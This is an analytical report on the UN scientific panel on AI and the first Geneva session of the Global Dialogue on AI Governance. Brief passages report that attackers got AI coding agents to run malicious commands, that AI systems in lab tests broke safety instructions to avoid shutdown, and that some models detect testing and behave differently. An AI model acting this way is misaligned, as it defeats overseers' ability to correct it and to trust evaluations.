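| Security and the environment | Attackers got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from AI models persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, personal autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
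| Management and governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effects |

One of the most relevant findings for an annual meeting is how quickly AI agents are improving. These systems can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long software tasks take human experts, then estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete in about half of its attempts. The Panel's chart shows that this length used to double every 6.6 months and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024.

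The difference between doubling every four months and every seven adds up quickly. Suppose an agent can handle a task that takes a person an hour. A year later, it would handle a task of about three hours at the slower rate or eight hours at the faster rate. In the ten months between the Geneva and New York sessions, the task length would grow by a factor of between 2.7 and 5.7. The Panel specified that the trend applies to "certain software tasks", and it listed complex projects and work in the physical world among the things AI still does unreliably.

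The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. These tests show that the behaviour is possible but don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

The Panel also described how AI models are changing computer security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. After it began using advanced models to look for them, it fixed 423 in April 2026. Attackers can use the same ability to find and exploit flaws. The developers of the most capable models restricted access for this reason, but they set their own thresholds for doing so, and nobody outside checks them.

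The Panel's evidence of benefits is more conditional than summaries of its work usually suggest. The screening in India saved patients' sight because clinics were already there to treat them. In an experiment in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and those with a tutor that gave hints did 127% better. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed when the researchers tested them later, so a minister who reads only the practice scores could easily buy the wrong product. The tutor's hints reduced this later underperformance.

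The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. The Panel contrasted the 15% fall among young American workers with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It took the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may well be true, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so the results may also differ because the studies covered different groups of workers.

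The Panel listed several questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to faster economic growth and how far AI raises the risk that somebody deliberately causes a pandemic. It also found little evidence on which governance instruments work, which makes it hard for governments to identify the best practices they meet at the Dialogue to share.

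### The evidence dilemma

The Panel built much of its case for urgency on what it calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make decisions with large consequences, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

The evidence comes late for several reasons. Developers know the most about their systems and largely decide what to share with governments. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests, and many tests have become too easy to distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently afterwards. Studies of social effects are slower still. Bengio told reporters that research on jobs often takes one or two years, during which the models keep improving.

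Waiting is risky because some mistakes are hard to undo. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. Acting early is also risky, because governments may regulate the wrong thing. Bengio said that nobody knows whether progress will stall or speed up, so governments should choose policies that make sense in either case. Requiring companies to report serious incidents might be one such policy, because it would be useful even if models stopped improving.

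The argument is a good reply to anyone who wants proof of harm before acting. It is much less useful for choosing between policies, because a government could use it to defend almost any precaution, including a bad one. The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and described ways to get evidence sooner: tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. Outside evaluators would need deeper access to companies' models for some of this work.

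### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The Panel cited an earlier assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), for the idea of an evidence dilemma. Bengio also chaired that report. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

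The Safety Report covers the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The Panel has fewer people but covers a much wider subject, including the benefits of AI, systems built for one task, human rights and the needs of developing countries. Unlike the Safety Report, the Panel also has a fixed place on the programme of a meeting open to every UN member.

A government that wants detail on the risks of advanced models will probably get more from the Safety Report than from the Panel. Agreement between them is not independent confirmation, because they share a chair and the Panel relied on the Safety Report for several of its claims about risk.

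### Why the Panel made no recommendations

Guterres introduced the report on 1 July and told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Bengio and Ressa, however, declined to make recommendations at the launch. When reporters asked what commitment they would seek in Geneva and why they had not proposed an international body to analyse models before release, they replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's job.

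Bengio argued that if the Panel recommended policies, its work would become politicised and governments would trust its evidence less. Scientists can establish what is true, he said, but people around the world want different things, and "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". Ressa said a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

A reporter from the news agency AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem without getting governments to act. Bengio answered that the UN had created the Dialogue to find agreement on policy, and that he, Ressa and many colleagues take part in policy debates outside the Panel. Ressa had already told another reporter that "the prescribing" would happen the following week in Geneva.

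The co-chairs have a strong case for not having the Panel recommend policy. The United States had already voted against the Panel, and a list of proposed regulations would have given other governments a reason to dismiss its evidence too. But the co-chairs expected too much of the Dialogue, which has no power to prescribe policy either. States asked the Panel for evidence and the Dialogue for discussion, and gave neither the job of turning the evidence into proposals. The closest step to that is the attempt to agree on common understandings in 2027.

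The Panel could do more without breaking its own rule by comparing options. For example, it could set out the likely results of governments requiring outside testing of models, and of not requiring it. The IPCC assesses ways to cut emissions in a similar manner. The Panel's planned brief on governance instruments and their effectiveness would be a natural place to start.

In practice the Panel has already crossed the line into making policy judgements. It wrote that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance is to regulate how systems of persuasion work rather than individual pieces of content. It also described a UN-based platform as a promising place for talks between developers, governments and scientists.

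Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the Panel with confronting the concentration of AI in a few companies but criticizes it for not recommending reforms to redistribute control. The founding resolution left the Panel little room to recommend such reforms, so the criticism is better directed at the states that wrote its mandate.

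### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had not explained how it secures its independence from companies and governments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They stressed that they had no evidence of capture, but objected that the Panel expects the public to trust its members as scientists. Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

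The critics' concerns about money and personal interests were well founded. The Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with technology-sector money. (The website that published the criticism has also received Omidyar money, as its editors disclosed.) But the Panel gave no amounts or conditions, and did not separate cash from in-kind support. It also published no declarations of its members' interests, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The Panel has good reason to publish them because some of its members come from the private sector, and doing so would take little effort.

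The critics asked whether governments can filter what the Panel writes. The closest thing to a reply is the United Nations FAQ, which officials wrote before the criticism appeared and which says the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The Panel also declared that it had full discretion over the content of its report. If these statements are true, the Panel has more freedom than the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

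According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the developing countries' bloc wanted governments during the negotiations to have some power to guide the Panel and a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries fiercely opposed any such influence. In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The Panel avoided that kind of review, but no government has approved its findings, so governments can disown them more easily than an IPCC summary they have approved.

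The UN's own influence is a smaller worry. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat and has its own policy goals, so Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the office's work and the science. The Panel has taken one step in this direction by having the three people who helped with drafting answer to it on content. But the case for separation will be stronger in 2027, when the same office also takes over coordination of the Dialogue's secretariat. Its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, announced the change in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

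Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of smoothing over disagreement, which its mandate requires it to document. The Panel reported a "broad consensus" and said that it did not expect any member to endorse every point. Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation. That is a reason to take the report seriously, as she intended, but a minister cannot tell from a shared minimum where the experts differ or how many of them disagree. The Panel did better on economics, where it set out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output.

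Another objection was that the Panel warned against safety tests run by developers and then relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is partly fair, because the Panel used developers' own accounts of their models' cybersecurity abilities without explaining how much weight it gave them. But METR is not a developer, and its doubling estimate does not rely on companies' claims.

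Most of the seven domains deal with subjects such as health, work, language, privacy and children, so the critics were less convincing when they argued that the Panel put advanced AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems. The Panel also wrote at length about companies' choices, and Bengio told reporters at the launch that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives", although Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* complains that the Panel defined AI by what systems can do and so left out the people who build them.

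Still, the Panel did not explain how it picked its topics. Anna Korhonen, who led the group on culture and autonomy, told the Geneva session that her colleagues had chosen four areas that seemed pressing and had enough evidence behind them. A similarly brief explanation for each domain would have answered much of the criticism.

On the day the Panel's members were appointed, the United Kingdom's delegate urged them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The preliminary report gives the number of meetings but does not include these procedures. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method, the first of their five proposals. The others were records of the Panel's deliberations, open treatment of disagreement, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding with a firewall between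 the scientists and the secretariat.

### Thematic briefs and the next report

The Panel reports yearly on a field that changes every few months, a problem that thematic briefs could partly solve. In July it announced plans for briefs on the environment, child safety, and governance instruments and their effectiveness, and said it might add others on space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. It does not appear to have issued any by early December 2026. A brief on child safety or governance instruments before May would give delegations in New York something more specific to discuss than another general survey.

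The Panel's next annual report will inform the New York session, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The members have had more time to prepare this report than the previous one, so time pressure will be a weaker excuse for missing procedures or a lack of outside review.

Bengio and Ressa also took questions from governments in the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, before the first report came out. Bengio said afterwards that many were about the gap between countries that build advanced AI and countries that cannot. The Panel has promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Such tasks could make its work more useful to governments, as long as the scientists remain free to turn down loaded questions.

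## What happened at the first session in Geneva in July 2026?

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments and stakeholders gave speeches and held four thematic discussions. Secretary-General Guterres asked AI companies to accept new rules on child safety and to disclose their environmental footprint.

Nobody negotiated or adopted a text. When an AFP reporter asked on the first day whether to expect a joint statement, Co-Chair Egriselda López pointed instead to the summary that she and her colleague would write afterwards, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The two published the summary on 8 September.

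### Six months of consultations

López is El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, and her Co-Chair, Rein Tammsaar, is Estonia's. Tammsaar told reporters on 6 July that they had worked on the session for 248 days, since the end of October 2025. Compare the Cloud reports that they began consulting governments and stakeholders in January. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, says in its reply to the Co-Chairs, *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), that they sent a letter on 18 March asking for views on the session's themes and structure.

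Stakeholders sent more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups and academics, finds the regional share striking. That share roughly matches the UN's membership, since the African and Asia-Pacific groups have 108 of the 193 members. But it is still a real change, because few of those countries had joined the earlier AI initiatives that the Advisory Body counted.

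Governments' top priority was capacity-building, while most other groups ranked safety first. *Compare the Cloud* called the split predictable. Many governments have little AI industry to regulate and want the means to build one, whereas researchers and campaigners often work on AI's harms.

The ranking probably comes from a single multiple-choice question. The submission form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, listed the seven subjects in the founding resolution and asked respondents to select at most four. A respondent could select both safety and capacity-building but could not rank one above the other. If the organisers ranked the subjects by how often each group selected them, a small difference in the totals could have produced the split.

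The question also covered priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so a health ministry might choose capacity-building because it plans to train staff, even if it considers safety more important for the world. The Co-Chairs had invited anyone to reply, so the answers represent only those who chose to. They are decent evidence that governments wanted to talk about capacity, but they don't show that governments cared little about safety.

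### The programme and the people who led it

The seven subjects became four thematic clusters. On 13 May the Co-Chairs invited governments and stakeholders to apply to lead them, and almost 200 people and organisations sent 366 expressions of interest. The Co-Chairs chose one minister and one person from outside government to lead each cluster, and announced their choices in a letter of 8 June, four weeks before the session (United Nations, 2026).

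| Cluster | Minister | Stakeholder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities and implications of AI | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon | Rashid Khan, Yellow.ai |
| 2. Capacity-building, access and digital foundations | Dominic Alexander Smith, Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation |
| 3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with interoperability | Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
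| 4. Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight | Óscar López Águeda, Spain | Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa |

The Co-Chairs said they had looked for expertise, a range of perspectives, and a balance of regions and genders. They chose ministers from Spain and Costa Rica, which had led the talks on the founding resolution, and none from a country that builds the most advanced models. Khan was the only one of the eight co-leads from a company. These choices mattered because the co-leads helped finalise the programme of each discussion and pick out its main points afterwards.

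The first morning began with a ceremony that included a ten-minute performance with AI agents and robotics. The Panel's co-chairs then presented their preliminary report. The timetable from eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* then allowed two hours for government speeches and one hour for a plenary with stakeholders. That afternoon, Clusters 1 and 2 met at the same time.

Clusters 3 and 4 met the next morning. Since cluster 3 alone lasted nearly three hours, a delegate interested in both safety and human rights must have had to choose between them or move between rooms. This is awkward because the forum is meant to help small delegations, some of which may have sent only one or two people.

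On the second afternoon, governments continued through the previous day's speakers' list, and people from other AI initiatives compared their work in a "Dialogue of Dialogues". In her closing remarks, López said one line from a small country's representative had stayed with her: "We are here not to be a footnote." The session had run over time, and she said she hoped there would be more time in future to hear all the speakers.

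### Why "transparency" means two different things

The most useful exchange in cluster 3 was about how to make countries' AI rules interoperable. A facilitator from the UN's intellectual property agency compared the problem to travelling with a laptop, which works in countries with different plugs and voltages if you have an adapter. The transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* shows that the panel then discussed how hard it is to build an equivalent for AI rules.

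Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, said that Japan and partners in Southeast Asia had compared the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 code for AI developers, with a framework from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. They found some gaps but many more similarities, and Iida thought that social and cultural differences explained many of the gaps. He suggested that other countries compare their rules in the same way.

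Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, was less optimistic. Infosys works in many countries and had tried using an AI model to match one set of rules to another. Ahmed said the model could quickly produce a rough match, but the details were much harder. For example, he said, a developer meets the transparency requirement in an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard by being able to explain its model, while the EU's AI Act requires it to provide evidence, including system logs. A company that could explain its model very well could therefore still break the European rule if it had kept no logs.

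Ahmed's example is a reason to be careful with Iida's result. Two frameworks will look very similar if one compares their general aims, since almost every government favours transparency. The differences appear in the controls that a company has to put in place. Ahmed wanted the participants to build a shared map of those controls. Somebody would have to do that work between sessions and update the map whenever a rule changed, but the Dialogue has no staff of its own.

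Bogantes Zamora had opened the discussion with a more modest plan, which she called "minimal viable interoperability". She said that before the New York session, countries should work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible ways to report incidents, and tests in more languages. They would recognize each other's tests and audits later.

Her plan would bring back AI incident reporting, which states had left out of the founding resolution. She also argued that poorer countries have a reason to care about technical standards, because whoever has the computing power also has more influence over which risks people measure and in which languages. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world.

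Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies. She proposed that participants define a shared baseline of good practice and use each annual session to measure progress against it. This would suit the Dialogue rather well, because it requires regular meetings and public comparison but no power to punish. Governments would still have to agree on the baseline.

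### The environment and Estonia's schools

The title of cluster 1 listed social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions, but not environmental ones. At the start of the discussion, the UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer objected to the omission and asked the organisers to name the environment on next year's agenda, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. She wanted people to count the minerals, water and electronic waste as well as the electricity, using shared methods instead of companies' marketing claims.

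Khan, as co-lead, immediately included the environment among the discussion's five themes. The resolution's open-ended list allowed this but did not require it, so a less sympathetic co-lead could easily drop the subject the following year.

The cluster also heard an interview with Estonia's president, Alar Karis, about AI in schools. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, asked how Estonia had kept AI from becoming just another classroom tool. Karis said his country had trained teachers first and started with pupils about two years away from university. Estonia was too small to build its own system, so OpenAI and Google had made a version for Estonian schools that discusses a question with pupils instead of just giving them the answer. Teachers can still use a blackboard, but they have to know the alternatives.

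States created the Dialogue to share this kind of practical experience, which also fits the Panel's evidence from Türkiye on AI tutors that give hints. Many other countries may find the bargaining harder to copy. Karis did not explain how a country of 1.3 million people had persuaded two of the world's largest AI developers to adapt their products. A government without Estonia's reputation for digital services might not get the same offer.

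### Guterres's four priorities

Guterres used his opening speech to propose what governments and companies should do. He drew three warnings from the Panel's report, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the persuasiveness of AI-generated lies. Guterres then set out four priorities:

- **Safety:** countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems (the most capable AI models at a given time) and on common ways to evaluate and verify their risks.
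- **Human rights:** people must make the decisions, and answer for them, when the stakes are high, as in courts, hospitals and policing.
- **Capacity:** governments should support a new network of AI training and research centres, and a global fund for skills, data and computing power.
- **Transparency:** AI companies should disclose what their systems cost the environment.

His priorities had changed since the launch in New York, where he had given the Dialogue three goals. He still included safety and repeated that incompatible rules raise costs, but he did not mention open-source tools, which had been part of his third goal. He also used "transparency" much more narrowly than states had in the founding resolution, where the word refers to AI systems themselves. In his sense, a company could be transparent by publishing its water use without revealing how it tests its models.

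The Secretary-General also spoke about autonomous weapons in his opening speech, although states had limited the Dialogue to non-military AI. He acknowledged the limit but said that "AI does not respect that line". He called for a ban under international law on machines that kill without human control. Delegates might have found it harder to raise the subject in the cluster discussions.

### The child safety pledge and the environmental initiative

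The most specific proposal in the speech was an AI Child Safety Pledge, with three rules for any AI system that a child can reach:

1. No company should deploy the system without safety tests designed for children and independent oversight.
2. No company should let its AI generate sexual images of children, and every company must detect, report and remove such images.
3. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

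The first rule would probably have the widest effect, because children can reach almost any chatbot on the open internet. A company would have to test nearly all its consumer products for child safety or find a reliable way to keep children out. Guterres did not specify who would provide the independent oversight.

The second is the easiest to defend, since any company would find it hard to oppose in public. The third is harder to carry out than it looks, because the system has to detect both that the user is a child and that the child is in distress, and somebody has to be available to help. In a country without a children's helpline, a chatbot that stops talking could leave the child with nobody to talk to.

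Two weeks before the session, Guterres had also proposed an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. It calls on every major AI company to measure and publish the full carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. These figures would be far more useful if companies calculated them in the same way, and the UN Environment Programme's official described the lack of a common method later that day.

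Both proposals are voluntary, so their value depends on who signs up. Guterres said that "a few companies have taken first steps" on environmental disclosure, but he named none. An AFP reporter asked whether the child safety pledge was ready for anyone to endorse. Tammsaar called it a great initiative and said he hoped it would bring tangible results, but he, López and Baerbock gave no date and named no signatories.

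Baerbock's answer suggested that companies respond faster to governments than to pledges. She told reporters about the chatbot Grok, which had let people digitally undress women and girls in photographs. After India made clear that the app could not operate there with this feature, she said, the feature was gone "within a very short time". India has a very large market, and a small country making the same threat alone might not get the same response. That is a good reason for countries to act together, but as Baerbock said, they don't have to wait for all 193 UN members to agree.

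### How many people and countries took part?

Officials gave several different attendance figures, and other organisations have repeated most of them.

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres, opening speech, 6 July | Not given | 193 |
| Tammsaar, opening remarks, 6 July | Nearly 4,000 | Not given |
| Bogdan-Martin, cluster 1, 6 July | Not given | 170 |
| Tammsaar, closing remarks, 7 July | More than 4,200 registered | Nearly 170 |
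| Co-Chairs' summary, 8 September | More than 3,000 | 163 |

The larger numbers most likely count people who registered, and the smaller ones count people who came. Tammsaar used the word "registered" in his closing remarks, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, but later accounts dropped it. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), for example, mentions over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The same difference would also explain why Tammsaar counted 1,800 organisations and other entities, while CADE, citing the summary, reports more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. However, the second figure also leaves out government bodies.

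Bogdan-Martin said she thought 170 countries had "picked up their badges", which suggests that people had arrived from more than the 163 countries that sent delegations. She may have been rounding, or counting countries from which only companies or civil society groups had come.

Guterres's 193 counts every UN member, but Tammsaar told reporters the same day that "we are not yet there".

The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), an account of a meeting with the Co-Chairs just after the session, gives a much lower figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. Registration cannot explain this figure, which may be a partial count or a mistake. The figures in the summary are the safest to use, because the Co-Chairs had two months to check them and the UN now gives 163 countries on its website. The Co-Chairs also counted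 more than 60 ministers.

### What the Co-Chairs wrote

Tammsaar promised at the close that the summary would faithfully reflect "both the convergence and the diversity of views". It came out nine weeks later and runs to 18 pages, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at New York University. The Co-Chairs observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office, sets out:

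1. AI holds great promise for development and innovation, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Countries remain divided by infrastructure, computing power, data, skills and institutions, so they need sustained investment and closer cooperation.
3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
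4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together and make existing initiatives more coherent.

The first two areas of the summary reflect the interest in capacity that governments expressed during the consultations. Both cover more than cheaper access to AI products. The Co-Chairs recorded a wish among poorer countries to develop and govern AI themselves. CADE notes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, but the Co-Chairs did not record any promise to fund it.

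Safety gets much less coverage in the four areas, although it was the top priority of most groups outside government, the first of Guterres's four priorities and the subject of a whole cluster. None of the areas mentions common tests, independent evaluation or standards for frontier systems. The closest references are to risks in the first area and interoperable approaches in the fourth. The Co-Chairs may well have judged correctly that governments were not close to agreement on these points. The omission still matters because López told reporters that the summary and the Panel's report would be the foundation for the 2027 talks on common understandings, so supporters of safety standards will start those talks without agreed text to build on.

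The leaders of the safety cluster, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, wanted more. Two weeks after the summary came out, they argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also called Geneva a "roadmap" for common rules. That is a generous description of the four areas, but it better fits what people had said in the safety cluster.

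The fourth area is the least informative. Before the session opened, the organisers had written on the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website that AI's opportunities and risks were real and that "no country can address either alone". People who doubted this had little reason to come to Geneva. Tammsaar's closing remarks had a similar problem. He said a common thread had emerged across the clusters, which was that the world lacked practical mechanisms rather than principles. Khan had said this in almost the same words when he opened cluster 1, before the discussion there began.

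Governments' statements show a disagreement over human rights that the wording of the third area does not reflect. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compared delegations' submissions. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, nor did Japan or Türkiye mention human rights. The scholars concluded that countries disagree about the need for a global approach based on human rights.

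That may be slightly too strong. A delegation with a few minutes to speak leaves out many things it supports, and Japan does not oppose human rights. All these countries had let the founding resolution pass with human rights among its seven subjects. But the topics a government chooses for a short statement are a fair guide to where it will put effort in a negotiation. The scholars expected the most progress on universal access to AI, which came up repeatedly and might lead to commitments.

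Protecting children looks like the firmest of the four agreements. The Center on International Cooperation also identifies it as a recurring theme. Tammsaar, president of UNICEF's executive board that year, thought countries could put political and ideological differences aside on this issue. But governments have not yet had to agree on anything difficult, such as how to check a user's age or which company is liable when a child is harmed.

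The centre thinks a universal forum like the UN has legitimacy because every country can take part, but that having so many countries makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum they all accept. The four areas are an example, since it is hard to imagine a government objecting to any of them.

### What civil society groups wanted

Civil society groups sent the largest share of stakeholders' written submissions, but they found it harder to take part in the discussion. Five coalitions described their experience in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) on 31 July, while the Co-Chairs were still preparing the summary. They praised the Co-Chairs' work and called the session an important start. Their main complaint was that stakeholders had few opportunities to engage directly with governments. They also thought women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented.

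Some of the obstacles were practical. The coalitions asked the organisers to help people from developing countries get visas, to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list, and to stop changing panels less than two weeks before the event. They also wanted a way to contribute for people who could not attend, or who attended but did not get to speak.

The format made real exchanges difficult even for those who spoke. Governments and stakeholders had to join speakers' lists in advance, and the moderator of the interoperability panel limited each person to three minutes. Under such rules, people mostly deliver prepared statements, and a minister does not have to answer a campaigner who disagrees. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! warned that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". Longer exchanges between fewer people might have been more useful, but the organisers would have had to turn away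 even more speakers.

Participants at the stakeholders' meeting after the session also said it was unclear how their contributions had affected the outcome, according to the Global Network Initiative's event report. A group that sent one of the more than 1,500 submissions cannot easily tell whether its submission changed anything. The Co-Chairs could fix this fairly easily in 2027 by publishing a short note on which proposals they had used and why they had set others aside.

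The coalitions asked the Co-Chairs to include many points in the summary. The table compares some of them with the four areas of convergence.

| What the coalitions asked for | In the four areas? |
|---|---|
| Human rights throughout the life of an AI system | Yes |
| Capacity to shape and govern AI, not only to use it | Yes |
| Participation by stakeholders | Yes, in general terms |
| Recognition that international law already applies to AI | No |
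| A precautionary approach to developing and deploying AI | No |
| Bans or moratoria on the most harmful uses | No |
| Cooperation on who is liable for harm | No |

The four areas of agreement include the coalitions' broad aims but not their requests that would constrain a government or a company. Inclusion in these areas is a high bar, because the Co-Chairs could record a proposal elsewhere in the summary without counting it as a point of agreement.

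Their proposed bans covered mass surveillance using biometric data such as faces, social scoring that leads to worse treatment, manipulative design, and systems that meaningfully add to the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also covered AI that enables lethal force, much of which falls outside the Dialogue's non-military mandate. The Co-Chairs could not have reported agreement on the whole list, but a narrower list might have had a better chance of agreement.

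The coalitions' more modest request was for the Co-Chairs to confirm that governments' existing human rights obligations cover AI. This would have created no new duties, but campaigners could have quoted it to their own governments.

The coalitions also wanted the New York session to name AI's environmental footprint as a priority, but none of the four areas mentions it. The UN Environment Programme and Guterres supported the idea, and apparently so did Tammsaar, who said in his closing remarks that environmental sustainability was "not a side topic".

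## What do the United States, China, Europe and developing countries want from it?

The United States is reluctant to have the Dialogue at all and wants it limited to discussion. China wants the UN to be the main place where countries agree on AI rules. The European Union wants independent science, human rights law and a proper role for stakeholders. Developing countries want an equal say and practical help. The four areas of agreement that the Co-Chairs reported in Geneva were broad enough to cover most of these aims.

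### How the United States came to object

The American objection is recent. According to CSIS, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, in 2020. It backed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

In early 2025 the Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. But that August it let the resolution founding the Dialogue pass, despite objecting to some of its wording.

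The Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch. At the debate, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States stayed away from the launch.

American diplomats continued to object in October, telling the Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive", according to the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025). In February 2026 they asked for the recorded vote on the Panel's members and called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", the United Nations reports.

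The administration let the resolution pass in August but attacked its results six months later, and the reason is not clear. The weak wording probably made the resolution easier to accept in August. By February the Panel had 40 named members, and the decision to appoint them gave Washington an easy chance to state its opposition officially.

Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke for the United States in Geneva about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). More than 60 ministers took part in the session, so sending an adviser showed how little importance Washington gave it.

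### The American case

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contains the fullest version of the argument. In it, Kratsios named the Dialogue as one of the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

Much of his argument is about sovereignty. He said that AI policy should serve the needs of particular people, so it has to be local, and that joining international efforts was either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". This is awkward for the Dialogue's supporters, because telling a sceptical government that the Dialogue has no power to make rules makes it easier to call the Dialogue symbolic.

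Kratsios also argued that a focus on speculative risks holds back innovation. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world left largely unused for decades. He said this focus also protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. A start-up in Nairobi can't spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over hundreds of millions of users the way a large developer can.

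He said that people will not trust AI without policies that protect the public, and that the two main things slowing its adoption in the United States are uncertainty about the rules and a lack of trust. He prefers that each sector update the rules it already has.

The administration's other reason is China. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington could respond by taking a leading role in UN bodies or by trying to keep them weak. CSIS thinks Kratsios has chosen the second, which leaves China more room in the meetings that go ahead anyway.

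Some of these criticisms don't fit the Dialogue well. Kratsios complained about its atmosphere before its first session, and in the consultations for that session governments ranked capacity-building first. The Dialogue also cannot adopt a text, so "centralized control" describes it poorly.

The American argument is stronger as a warning about where the talks might lead. Early drafts of the founding resolution included a standing plenary and a declaration. In September 2026 Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A government that dislikes this direction has reason to worry, but it would be more likely to stop such a plan by sending senior negotiators than by staying away.

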